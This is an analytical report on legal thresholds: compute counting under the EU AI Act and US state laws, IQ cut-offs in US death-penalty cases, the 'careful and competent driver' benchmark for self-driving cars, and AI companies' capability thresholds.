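The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, which leaves room for disagreement about what to count. The European Commission's general rule is to count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. Its guidelines settle many specific cases but do not bind courts.

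| Use of computation | Counts towards the EU total? |
|---|---|
| Main training run and the developer's later fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including samples the developer discards | Yes |
| Training earlier models whose parameters the developer merges into the new one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Failed synthetic-data experiments, and research that only teaches the staff something | No |
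| Testing the model for weaknesses | No |
| Training the larger parent model used in distillation | No |

The rule on distillation is the most lenient. Suppose a company trains a model with 10^26 FLOP, never releases it, and uses its outputs to train a smaller model. If the larger model generates the training data privately, the compute used to generate the data counts toward the smaller model's total, but the compute used to train the larger model does not. The smaller model could inherit much of the larger model's ability and stay under the EU's 10^25 threshold. New York's first version of RAISE addressed this case directly, but the amended definition appears to have dropped that provision.

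The Commission does not count compute used to generate synthetic data that anyone can access, because nobody can reliably tell public synthetic text from other public text. A developer could therefore apparently lower its total by publishing the data it generated.

In the EU, a developer's own fine-tuning counts toward the compute threshold however late it happens. Another company that modifies the model becomes responsible for the new version only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this as exceptional. For Llama 3 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure must use a third of the legal threshold instead, about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, so for a very large model it faces a lower limit than a company that knows the figure.

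SB 53 counts the compute used for fine-tuning and other modifications as well as for the initial training. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* describes a similar rule for New York. The rules are less clear for a company that retrains someone else's published model. If the company must count the original training run, a modest amount of fine-tuning could take its total over 10^26 operations.

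### Estimating a training run

Developers can also estimate compute from the hardware, using the Commission's second formula:

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips, L the length of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of each chip in FLOP per second, and U the utilisation, the average share of peak speed that the chips achieve.

Suppose a developer uses 20,000 Nvidia H100s for 60 days at 40% utilisation. Sixty days is 5,184,000 seconds, and the European Commission takes the H100's peak as 989 trillion FLOP per second. The total is 20,000 × 5,184,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4, or about 4.1 × 10^25 FLOP. This is about four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one.

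At 30% utilisation the total would be 3.1 × 10^25, and at 50% it would be 5.1 × 10^25. The legal result is the same at 30%, 40% and 50%, because each total is above the EU threshold and below 10^26. Utilisation would have to fall below about 10% for the run to stay under the EU threshold. To reach 10^26, it would have to rise to about 98%, which no real training run achieves. At 40%, the developer would cross the EU threshold after about 15 days.

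Utilisation is also the figure most open to argument. Chip monitoring software usually reports the share of time the chip is busy, which can be close to 100% even when the chip does far less arithmetic than its peak speed allows. Two engineers who define utilisation differently could report compute totals that differ by a factor of two.

The number format also affects the count because the Commission, unlike the export rules, counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. If the same run used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the H100's peak speed, and reached 40% of that peak for the same chip time, it would count as about 8.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

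The Commission accepts any estimate that the developer believes is accurate to within 30%. A developer that reports 8 × 10^24 might therefore have used 1.04 × 10^25. A model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the threshold. This margin is wide for a physical quantity, but frontier developers plan runs well outside this range.

New York's abandoned spending test would have been harder to apply. The run in the example takes 28.8 million chip-hours, which cost $58 million at $2 an hour and $115 million at $4. The developer could be above or below a $100 million threshold depending on the price in its cloud contract.

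### How well compute tracks capability

Training compute has become a less reliable guide to capability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier in 2025, even though GPT-5 was more capable. According to Epoch, OpenAI got better returns from additional training of a smaller model than from a larger initial run. A threshold between the two models' compute levels would have covered GPT-4.5 but missed GPT-5.

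DeepSeek's V3, the base for its R1 model, is a clearer example of a strong model below the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The first formula gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. That is about a third of the threshold, not counting the extra training for R1. The Commission could designate such a model, but it would have to notice the model first.

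Training totals also omit the computation a model does when people use it. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and an operator can run a model many times on one problem and keep the best result. In *Beyond Training*, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester gives an example in which an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers directly might take only 10^24 in one that does much more computation at run time. The figures are illustrative, but a model trained with 10^24 FLOP would be ten times below the EU threshold and a hundred times below the American ones.

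Legislators could not easily add run-time compute to the count. Each user chooses how much compute to use on a question, and the developer of a published model may never know the amount. The US chip-rental rule of November 2026 restricts run-time compute for Chinese companies, but it applies to data centres and does not identify which models are dangerous.

The thresholds cover more models each year. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites an estimate that training compute for frontier systems has doubled about every six months. At that rate, it grows from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP in about 20 months. According to The Stack, a technology news site, Epoch had identified at least 201 models above the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP by the time that rule took effect in August 2025.

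Outsiders disagree about how many models have crossed the higher thresholds. Epoch estimates that xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 are above 10^26. Brookings, a Washington think tank, wrote in its guide to SB 53 that no current model met that threshold and that it was several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The second claim cannot be right, since Llama 3 405B was within a factor of three of the threshold.

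One response is to raise the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance* cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues to move the EU figure to 10^26 and review it periodically, which would keep the rule aimed at the few largest developers. But better training methods let developers reach a given ability with less compute, so each increase would exempt models as capable as those the law was written to cover.

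### Compute as a first filter

Despite these gaps, counting compute lets officials start asking questions during training. Compute is also harder to understate than a capability score, because a developer would have to misreport how many chips it used or for how long.

The EU uses its compute threshold as a first filter and can correct some of the resulting mistakes later. A developer whose model is above the threshold but unremarkable can rebut the presumption of systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that turns out to be dangerous. These corrections depend on capability evidence, which is subject to measurement error, but officials need it only for disputed cases. California and New York make the compute count part of the legal definition, so a developer above 10^26 operations has no comparable way to argue that its model is harmless, and a dangerous model below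 that figure is outside the law.

For this reason the EU's design seems better suited to a weak proxy. The 10^25 threshold also covers models that 10^26 would miss, and wrongly covering a model costs a large company little compared with training it. The difficulty is with models that stay under the threshold and that nobody reports.

### Who checks the figure

*Hardware-Level Governance* finds that the EU and US regimes it reviews rely on developers to calculate and report their own training compute, with no independent technical way to check the figures or confirm that a developer has disclosed every run.

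An auditor could still check a developer's declared total against cloud companies' billing records, which already list the type of chip and the number of chip-hours each customer uses. In the example above, 28.8 million hours on H100s gives a ceiling of about 1.03 × 10^26 FLOP at 16-bit precision, and the developer would have to explain why its declared total was lower. These records do not cover developers that own their data centres, and a customer can split its work between several cloud companies.

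On 2 August 2026 the Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, evaluate models itself, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The July 2026 package delayed other parts of the AI Act but left these rules on schedule (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

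The office is small for this work. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support testing and opened a channel for whistleblowers. Officials might be most likely to learn of an undeclared training run from a whistleblower.

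The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One asked developers about safety, security, external evaluations and monitoring of released models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about recent safety incidents, including how many had happened and how the companies had changed their practices. None of the questions described in these accounts concerns compute totals. That month, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders that the most demanding duties depend on developers' own declarations. They asked the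 EU to build the capacity to verify developers' compute claims.

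## IQ cut-offs in US death-penalty law

US states may not execute people with intellectual disability, and many use an IQ of about 70 as part of the definition. Courts have argued since 2002 over this threshold, which compares a person with the rest of the population. Although psychologists have relied on IQ tests for about a century, Supreme Court justices still disagree about how a judge should treat a score of 74.

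### How an IQ score is made

An IQ score is based on how a person's number of correct answers compares with other people's. The publisher gives the test to a large sample of the population, called the norm group, ranks the results, and converts each rank to a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores spread) of about 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below the mean. If scores follow a bell curve, about 2.3% of people score 70 or lower.

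About 4.8% of people score 75 or lower, so raising the cut-off from 70 to 75 roughly doubles the number of people below it. The norm group also contains few people with scores this low. In an age group of 200, a publisher would expect only about five to score 70 or lower.

A person's score also varies from one test to the next. Psychologists define a person's "true" IQ as the average score they would get over many independent tests, which nobody can take in practice. The standard error of measurement is the typical distance between a single score and that average.

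### Atkins, Hall and Moore

Daryl Atkins shot and killed a US airman, Eric Nesbitt, during a robbery. One psychologist testified that Atkins had an IQ of 59, and another that his intelligence was at least average. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that executing people with intellectual disability is cruel and unusual punishment, which the Eighth Amendment forbids. The majority reasoned that such people are less culpable, that the threat of execution is less likely to deter them, and that they face a greater risk of wrongful execution because they more often confess falsely.

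The justices cited clinical definitions with three parts: significantly below-average intellectual functioning, serious difficulty with everyday skills (adaptive functioning), and onset before the age of 18. In one footnote they put the upper IQ limit for mild disability at "approximately 70", and in another they gave the usual cut-off as between 70 and 75. They left the states to decide how to enforce the ban.

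Florida's courts read state law as requiring an IQ score of 70 or lower before a prisoner could offer any other evidence of intellectual disability. Freddie Lee Hall, whose teachers had repeatedly identified him as intellectually disabled, had taken nine IQ tests over 40 years, with scores from 60 to 80. A judge excluded the two scores below 70 on evidentiary grounds, leaving seven between 71 and 80, and the state courts rejected his claim.

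In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court struck down Florida's rule by five votes to four. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that intellectual disability "is a condition, not a number", and that a score of 71 generally indicates a range of 66 to 76, with 95% confidence. When a score falls within the test's margin of error, the state must let the prisoner present other evidence, such as school records and testimony about how he coped with daily life.

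The decision did not rule out numerical limits. Hall did not challenge states that used a fixed line at 75, and the majority did not count them among the states with rules like Florida's. In practice, the decision requires courts to hear more evidence when a defendant's score is just above 70.

Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, objected to the size of this zone. The majority had used a general margin of five points, but the standard error on Hall's most recent test was 2.16. Two standard errors are about 4.3 points, so the 95% range around a score of 75 would extend down only to about 70.7. A fixed limit of 75 would let a prisoner with that score continue with his claim even though 70 lay outside that range.

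Alito also argued that the margin weakened the burden of proof. States may require prisoners to prove that they are more likely than not to have an intellectual disability. Assuming a standard error of 2, Alito calculated that a prisoner who scores 72 has about a 17% chance of a true IQ of 70 or lower, and one who scores 74 has only about a 2.5% chance. The same method gives Hall about a 32% chance from his score of 71 alone. On these figures, a score just above 70 cannot prove disability by itself, but the majority used the margin only to decide whether a court must hear other evidence.

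Before *Moore v. Texas* (2017) reached the Supreme Court, a Texas court had accepted two of Moore's seven IQ scores, 74 and 78. The error range for the 74 was 69 to 79. The Texas judges decided that his true IQ was in the upper part of that range, partly because he had probably been depressed and made little effort during the test. The Supreme Court ruled that a prisoner's personal circumstances cannot narrow a test's error range, so the Texas judges had to consider how Moore functioned in daily life.

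### Ageing norms

The level of ability an IQ cut-off represents can also change without a change in the law. Average performance on IQ tests rose by about 0.3 points a year during much of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. At that rate, a test calibrated to the population of 20 years ago gives scores about 6 points too high. Someone who scored 74 on it would score about 68 against the current population.

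This error is larger than the five-point margin in *Hall*, and because it pushes scores in one direction, retaking the same test would not average it out. A new edition with a fresh norm group would immediately lower scores, some to below 70, without any change in ability. A court could subtract 0.3 points for each year since the publisher tested the norm group, but that average rate may not hold for every test, period or level of ability. The Supreme Court's opinions in *Hall* and its 2026 sequel, *Hamm v. Smith*, do not discuss ageing norms.

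In his *Hall* dissent, Alito described how the leading US professional association on intellectual disability had also changed its cut-off, from 70 to a range of 70 to 75 in 1992, then back to about 70 in 2002. By 2000 only four states had adopted the 1992 definition, while 44 still used the one from 1983. Alito worried that courts that follow professional opinion would have to keep deciding which version to use.

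### Joseph Smith's five scores

*Hall* and *Moore* did not settle how to combine several IQ scores. That question reached the Supreme Court in the case of Joseph Clifton Smith, whom Alabama had sentenced to death for fatally beating Durk Van Dam in 1997. Smith scored 75 in 1979, 74 in 1982, 72 in 1998 (the year he was convicted), 78 in 2014 and 74 in 2017, according to WHEE's *Supreme Court narrowly spares ‘intellectually disabled’ murderer from execution*. He took the first two tests during his school years, long before he had any legal reason to score badly.

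Alabama's definition requires "significantly subaverage intellectual functioning (an IQ of 70 or below)", and Smith had never scored that low. A federal district court still found him intellectually disabled in 2021. The judge called it a close case, noted that the error range for his score of 72 went down to 69, and then relied on evidence about his schooling and daily life.

That evidence also conflicted. *Supreme Court dismisses Alabama’s bid to execute inmate with borderline intellectual disability* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Smith did mathematics at a kindergarten level and read at a fourth-grade level at the time of the crime. On a later test, he read at an eleventh-grade level.

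The federal appeals court upheld the finding in 2023, apparently because the margin of error on Smith's lowest score extended down to 69. The Supreme Court sent the case back for clarification. The appeals court then explained that it had considered all the scores together with the expert testimony, and upheld the finding again.

On 21 May 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court dismissed Alabama's appeal in *Hamm v. Smith* by five votes to four, without ruling on how to combine IQ scores. Smith therefore cannot be executed. Sonia Sotomayor and Ketanji Brown Jackson explained their votes in a concurring opinion, and the other three justices in the majority wrote nothing. *Divided Supreme Court decision bars Alabama from executing an inmate* (Fritze, 2026) quotes the law professor Steve Vladeck, who inferred that Brett Kavanaugh and Amy Coney Barrett were willing to side with Smith but preferred not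 to join Sotomayor's opinion.

### Combining the scores

Alabama suggested several ways to combine scores, including the median, the average, a composite score and the highest score. Sotomayor pointed out that none of the experts at Smith's hearing had used any of them, and that apparently no state legislature or court had required one. The choice of method changes the estimate:

| Method | Result for Smith |
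|---|---|
| Lower end of the lowest score's error range | 69 |
| Lowest score | 72 |
| Composite score, on the assumptions below | About 72 to 74 |
| Median | 74 |
| Average | 74.6 |
| Highest score | 78 |

Alito, in the main dissent, thought that courts could use any sound method. He preferred the composite score, which treats the tests as parts of one longer test. For n tests the calculation is

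composite = 100 + (sum of the scores' differences from 100) / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

where r is the correlation between the tests, a measure of how closely people's results on one match their results on another. Smith's differences from 100 add up to −127. If r is 0.9, his composite score is 100 − 127/√23, or about 73.5. If r is 0.8, it is about 72.3. Both are below his average because scoring about 25 points under the mean on five different tests is rarer than doing so on one.

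The composite has its own error range. Suppose each test had a standard error of 3 points, as the 1998 test did. If the correlation between tests were 0.9, the 95% range for Smith would be about 70.8 to 76.3, which excludes 70. If it were 0.8, the range would be about 69.4 to 75.2, which includes 70. Under Alito's approach, a court could reject Smith's claim on the scores alone in the first case but not in the second, so his eligibility for execution could depend on a correlation that no expert had presented in court.

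Alito also argued that judges should trust higher scores more, because illness, anxiety or deliberate failure can lower a score while nothing can raise it above a person's ability. That goes too far, because practice from earlier tests, lucky guesses and outdated norms can all raise scores. The *Hall* majority listed the first two among the reasons that scores vary. Even so, poor effort probably causes larger errors than lucky guesses do, and defendants facing execution have a reason not to try.

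Sotomayor cited the American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities for the opposite view, that someone whose scores are all far below 100 may have an even lower true score. The association attributed this to regression to the mean, though that normally pulls an estimate back towards 100. Smith's figures show that the association's argument works better for composite scores.

### A fixed number or clinical judgement

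The main argument for a fixed number is consistency. Alito warned that without one, a prisoner's life will depend on which expert a judge finds more credible. Smith's case supports his point. Alabama's expert measured Smith's IQ at 74 but concluded that he was not disabled, while Smith's expert measured it at 78 but concluded that he was. The district court acknowledged that its decision depended largely on which expert it believed.

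Alito added that *Atkins* had replaced case-by-case decisions by juries with a rule for a category of people, and that the category matters little if judges now decide each case on details such as whether a prisoner could shop for groceries or keep a bank account. He also thought the lower courts had repeated the Texas court's mistake in *Moore*, this time by using personal circumstances to lower an IQ estimate.

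Sotomayor replied that the district court had accepted the full error ranges without altering any score, found them inconclusive and turned to other evidence, as *Hall* and *Moore* required. The American Psychological Association told the Court that a clinician could reasonably find that Smith met the intellectual part of Alabama's definition. Clinicians also do not diagnose intellectual disability from IQ alone, since someone who scores above 70 may cope with daily life no better than someone who scores below it.

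The two sides disagree partly about what the number 70 is for. If Alabama requires a true IQ of 70 or lower, Smith's scores make the finding hard to defend, because every figure in the table is above 70 except the lowest end of one error range. If 70 is a guide to whether someone's intellectual functioning is significantly below average, judges can reasonably consider how he reasons and learns outside the test. Alabama's definition can be read either way because it puts the number in brackets after the description.

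A fixed number would still leave some room for expert judgement. Sotomayor noted that one of Alito's three suggested methods lets an expert decide where a prisoner's scores cluster. Clinical judgement also needs some limit. Smith's lawyer accepted that several high enough scores could settle a case even if one score was 71, but would not say how high they had to be.

Justice Clarence Thomas, who also dissented, would overrule *Atkins* and abandon the threshold, partly because he considers it unworkable. Sotomayor saw little sign of confusion in the lower courts. Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases since *Hall* in which courts evaluated several IQ scores, though Alito counted at least 56 in which the issue arose.

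A month after dismissing Alabama's appeal, the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of Victor Saldaño, a Texas prisoner with four IQ scores. Totenberg (2026, *Supreme Court declines to hear Texas man's intellectual disability case*) reports that experts for both the defence and the state had found him ineligible for execution, but he is now likely to be executed. Lawyers on both sides had agreed that he should be able to present his evidence to a state appeals court (Runnels, 2026, *SCOTUS denies intellectual disability claim for Texas death row inmate*).

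## The "careful and competent human driver" standard for self-driving cars

The rules for self-driving cars compare a machine with a human driver whose conduct legislators describe as careful and competent, whereas an IQ cut-off compares a person with a ranked population. For a few traffic situations, regulators have replaced that description with a formula a computer can run.

### The Automated Vehicles Act 2024

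The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the transport secretary to authorise a car to drive itself on roads in Great Britain if it can do so safely and legally. The Act defines "safely" only as travelling to "an acceptably safe standard". Ministers must supply the detail in a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make the safety of authorised vehicles "equivalent to, or higher than, that of careful and competent human drivers" and to make roads safer with these vehicles than without them.

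British courts already apply a similarly worded standard to human drivers. Driving is careless if it falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver, and magistrates decide case by case what that means.

The UK government's draft statement, published in June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), sets the standard at "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers and lists ten principles. For example, self-driving cars should obey traffic law and the Highway Code, respond to hazards early, and adapt to road and weather conditions. The consultation closed on 9 September. In October the trade association techUK reported in *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* that officials were about to analyse the responses. Parliament must then approve the final text, so nobody has yet applied the standard to a car. The law firm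 CMS expects the whole system to be in operation in the second half of 2027 (*UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*).

Officials found no agreed definition of careful and competent driving. People in the department's workshops thought the phrase somewhat ambiguous, and most described it in terms of behaviour, such as anticipating hazards. But the department says the standard is higher than that of an average driver, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. For lane-keeping systems, the Dutch vehicle authority is considering a more concrete reference group, made up of drivers good enough to enter the training programme for driving examiners. Testers could find such drivers and measure how they drive.

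Some people suggested a numerical target, such as requiring self-driving cars to have a set percentage fewer collisions than human drivers or to match the safest few per cent of them. The Department for Transport rejected this for now. British trials are too small to give statistically significant results, and crash risk varies between types of road. Some police forces have also had trouble recording collisions, which makes local comparisons unreliable. Above all, officials must decide whether to authorise a car before it has a crash record.

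The draft therefore relies on behaviours that officials can test in advance. The reasoning is that if each vehicle behaves like a careful and competent driver, the vehicles together will be as safe as such drivers. Learner drivers get their licences in a similar way, by showing an examiner how they drive. An examiner can assume that a learner who copes with one busy junction will cope with most others, but software may not generalise like that.

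The wording is also open to dispute. One principle asks cars to be "considerate around" pedestrians, cyclists and other people at greater risk. Clinch and Chamberlayne's law firm objects, in *Stewarts Responds To Department For Transport*, that this seems weaker than the careful and competent standard.

### A model driver in UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) is much more precise but covers a much smaller task, automated lane keeping, in which a car steers and brakes for itself on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate oncoming traffic. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the original maximum speed of 60 km/h to 130 km/h.

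The system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". To decide what is preventable, the regulation uses the simulated performance of a "competent and careful human driver". It covers three situations: another car cuts in, a car ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one, or the car ahead brakes suddenly. An annex offers two model drivers as guidance. One of them, called here the fixed-delay model, has these values for a cut-in:

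| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| The other car counts as cutting in | More than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane |
| Time to perceive the risk | 0.4 seconds |
| Delay before braking starts | 0.75 seconds |
| Time for braking to build up | 0.6 seconds |
| Full braking force | 0.774 g, or about 7.6 m/s² |
| Closing time that counts as dangerous | Under 2 seconds |

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. The model driver brakes in a straight line and never steers.

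### One cut-in, worked through

Suppose a car with automated lane keeping is travelling at 108 km/h (30 m/s) when a car in the next lane, doing 72 km/h (20 m/s), moves across in front of it. The gap between them shrinks by 10 metres every second until the automated car brakes. Timing starts when the other car drifts more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane.

| Stage | Duration | Gap closes by |
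|---|---|---|
| Perceiving the risk | 0.4 s | 4.0 m |
| Delay before braking | 0.75 s | 7.5 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 5.5 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 1.0 s | 3.9 m |
| Total | 2.8 s | 21.0 m |

If the gap was 25 m when the clock started, the model driver matches the other car's speed with about 4 m to spare, so the crash counts as preventable and a system that hit the other car would have failed. If the gap was 19 m, the model driver hits the other car at a speed difference of about 20 km/h, so the crash counts as unpreventable. The boundary is at 21 m, and each extra tenth of a second of reaction time would raise it by a metre.

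The other model driver in the annex, the Fuzzy Safety Model, predicts whether the two cars' paths will cross, waits 0.75 seconds, and then brakes in proportion to the danger, at up to 6 m/s². Suppose the other car moves sideways at 1.5 m/s. The gap is 21.5 m when the car starts to move, a quarter of a second before the fixed-delay model detects the movement. With full braking, the Fuzzy Safety Model needs about 18 m, so it can avoid the crash that the fixed-delay model cannot.

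The regulation's main text also contains a binding rule for cut-ins. The system must avoid the crash if

T > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

where v is the closing speed in metres per second and T is the time to collision, in seconds, when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 m over the lane line. The 6 is a braking rate in m/s², and the 0.35 allows for a delay in seconds. The rule applies if the other car holds its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds.

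At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the system must avoid the crash if T is more than 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 m. With a lane 3.5 m wide and a car 1.8 m wide, the gap in the 19 m case is about 13 m at that moment, so the system must avoid a crash that the fixed-delay model classes as unpreventable. Two testers who use the same formula will get the same result, but using a different formula can reverse it.

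### How the model drivers compare with people

Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman (2024) checked both model drivers against real ones in *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval*. They used 38 near-crashes from a US study that recorded more than 3,000 volunteers in their everyday driving. In each, a slower car cut in and the driver braked in time. They reconstructed the cars' movements from video and radar, removed the driver's braking, and let each model driver respond instead.

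The fixed-delay model reacted in 34 of the 38 cases and braked later than the human in 27 of them, typically by half a second. It crashed in three cases, compared with 24 if there had been no braking. Olleja and colleagues traced the three crashes to cars that moved across quickly. The model reacts only to the other car's position, and its delays stay the same however urgent the situation is.

The Fuzzy Safety Model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 cases, and more than two seconds earlier in five. It once braked for a car two lanes away. An overcautious model can make the legal test too strict, because it will classify as preventable some crashes that no careful person could have prevented.

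The sample is small, and it favours the human drivers because only cases in which the driver avoided a crash were selected. This bias is probably slight, since only three of the original 685 cut-ins ended in a crash. The researchers also left out drivers who swerved, whom a model that only brakes cannot represent. But these volunteers were not chosen for their skill, and two-thirds were under 35. A model of a careful and competent driver should do better than them, but the fixed-delay model did worse.

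### Counting crashes

A regulator could avoid modelling a human driver by comparing the crash rates of self-driving cars and human drivers. The largest comparison that the Department for Transport cites comes from Waymo, a US company that runs driverless taxis. Over 56.7 million miles without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, its cars had 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, according to the company's own peer-reviewed research. A separate study of insurance claims, also using Waymo's data, covered 25.3 million miles and found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than among drivers generally.

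Serious crashes are rare, so even 56.7 million miles leaves a wide confidence interval. If human drivers would have had 13 serious-injury crashes over that distance, an 85% reduction means that Waymo's cars had two. Assuming crashes occur independently, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is about 0.24 to 7.2 crashes. The reduction relative to the human drivers in the comparison could therefore be as small as 44% or as large as 98%.

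The result depends much more on which drivers the cars are compared with. The department reads Waymo's figures as evidence that the cars are safer than an average driver, which is a lower standard than careful and competent. Suppose careful and competent drivers have half as many serious crashes as average ones, or 6.5 over the same distance. The interval for Waymo's cars would then run from 96% fewer serious crashes than those drivers to 11% more. The same driving record would show that the cars are safer than average drivers, but not whether they match careful and competent ones.

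A taxi fleet in a few US cities also meets different traffic from a British motorist on country lanes, and the department warns that Waymo's results may not hold for other companies or for the UK. Under its draft principles, any comparison with human drivers should use similar locations and represent British drivers who are sober, attentive and law-abiding. Police record crashes, but measuring that group's crash rate would be difficult because nobody records how many miles people drive while paying attention.

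Assuming the same rate of 13 serious crashes per 56.7 million miles, a fleet only 20% safer than human drivers would have to drive about 235 million miles to show at 95% confidence that it was safer at all. Regulators therefore cannot base a first approval on crash rates, though they can use them later to confirm or overturn it.

### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's guide, identifies the rules as Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Both cover every system that does all the driving, including those that may ask a person to take over.

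The new rules again require self-driving cars to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, but only "as a general concept", according to draft wording quoted by the Department for Transport. They give no single formula for this standard. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a commentary by another law firm, Sidley, explains that a manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe enough to sell.

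Manufacturers must also have an audited system for managing safety throughout the vehicle's life, show that their simulations are credible, and report on performance after release (UN News, 2026). Vehicles must record safety data. Bennett Jones adds that the driving software may not modify itself by learning on the road, so the approved system should stay the same until the manufacturer updates it.

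Under the proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, manufacturers would explain how they define a competent and careful driver and how they apply the definition, including national differences. No method would be presumed better than another. Two companies could therefore compare their cars with different hypothetical drivers and both win approval if auditors accepted their arguments.

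A company with a lane-keeping system might also be able to avoid the older formulas. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) describes a proposal to exempt systems from Regulation 157 if they have already been approved under the new rules. The proposal would replace a narrow test that anyone can repeat with a wider one that depends on the auditors' judgement. The wider test seems necessary for city driving, where the three situations in Regulation 157 cover only a small part of what can happen.

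### What makes the formula work

Regulation 157 can use a comparison with human drivers as a test partly because the task is narrow. The car stays on a divided road, and the model driver has to handle only three situations. Engineers can measure the relevant distances, speeds and times to within small errors. Cut-ins are also common enough that researchers can collect hundreds and check a model driver against them.

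Replacing the human driver with a formula removes most of the remaining uncertainty. Testers don't have to recruit drivers, decide who counts as competent, or account for day-to-day variation in a driver's performance. Regulators can run the comparison in simulation before the car goes on sale, across every combination of speed and gap they choose.

Choosing the fixed-delay model's values also meant choosing which drivers to use as the reference group. A delay of 0.75 seconds sets how good a driver the machine must match, even though it looks like a measurement. Olleja and colleagues point out that the regulation gives no source or reason for the model's values, though a Japanese industry document gives some background. A manufacturer could tune its software to match the model driver without improving it in situations the formula omits.

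Much of what people mean by careful driving happens in those situations. Careful drivers slow down before a blind junction, leave room for a cyclist who looks unsteady, and notice when the driver alongside is about to change lanes. Many of them avoid the emergency, so they never need to brake as hard as the model does.

For the rest, Regulation 157 sets a general duty that the system must be free of "unreasonable risk", defined as more risk than a competently and carefully driven manual vehicle would pose. There is no formula for measuring this. The national authority that approves the vehicle judges whether it meets the duty from the manufacturer's documents, spot checks, and tests on tracks and public roads.

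## AI developers' own capability thresholds

Regulators wrote the model driver in UN Regulation 157, but AI companies have written most of the thresholds for dangerous abilities in their own models. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its first policy setting such thresholds in September 2023. After a 2024 summit in Seoul, the number of companies with such a policy reached twelve, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). In a typical framework, if a model can help someone do a certain dangerous thing, the company promises certain safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous answers or better protection against theft of the model.

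### The wording

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, which Anthropic calls CB-1 in its reports on its models, covers AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. Anthropic gives an undergraduate degree in science or engineering as an example of such a background.

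The higher threshold, CB-2, covers AI that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new kinds of weapon. A model meets the threshold if a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes could use it in place of one of the world's few hundred leading specialists.

Other companies set different thresholds, and the table paraphrases the main ones. The OpenAI and Google DeepMind entries come from the companies' 2025 frameworks. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules.

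| Subject | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known biological or chemical weapons | Significant help to people with basic technical backgrounds | Meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training, compared with the tools of 2021 | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyberattack | No threshold | High: automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the finding and use of software flaws. Critical: does so against many well-defended critical systems without human help | Help with high-impact attacks that adds expected harm on a severe scale |
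| AI research | Replaces all the company's research scientists and engineers, or doubles the pace of AI progress | High: equals a strong mid-career engineer assisting every researcher, compared with 2024 | Substantially accelerates AI progress, or automates the work of any Google team that improves AI |

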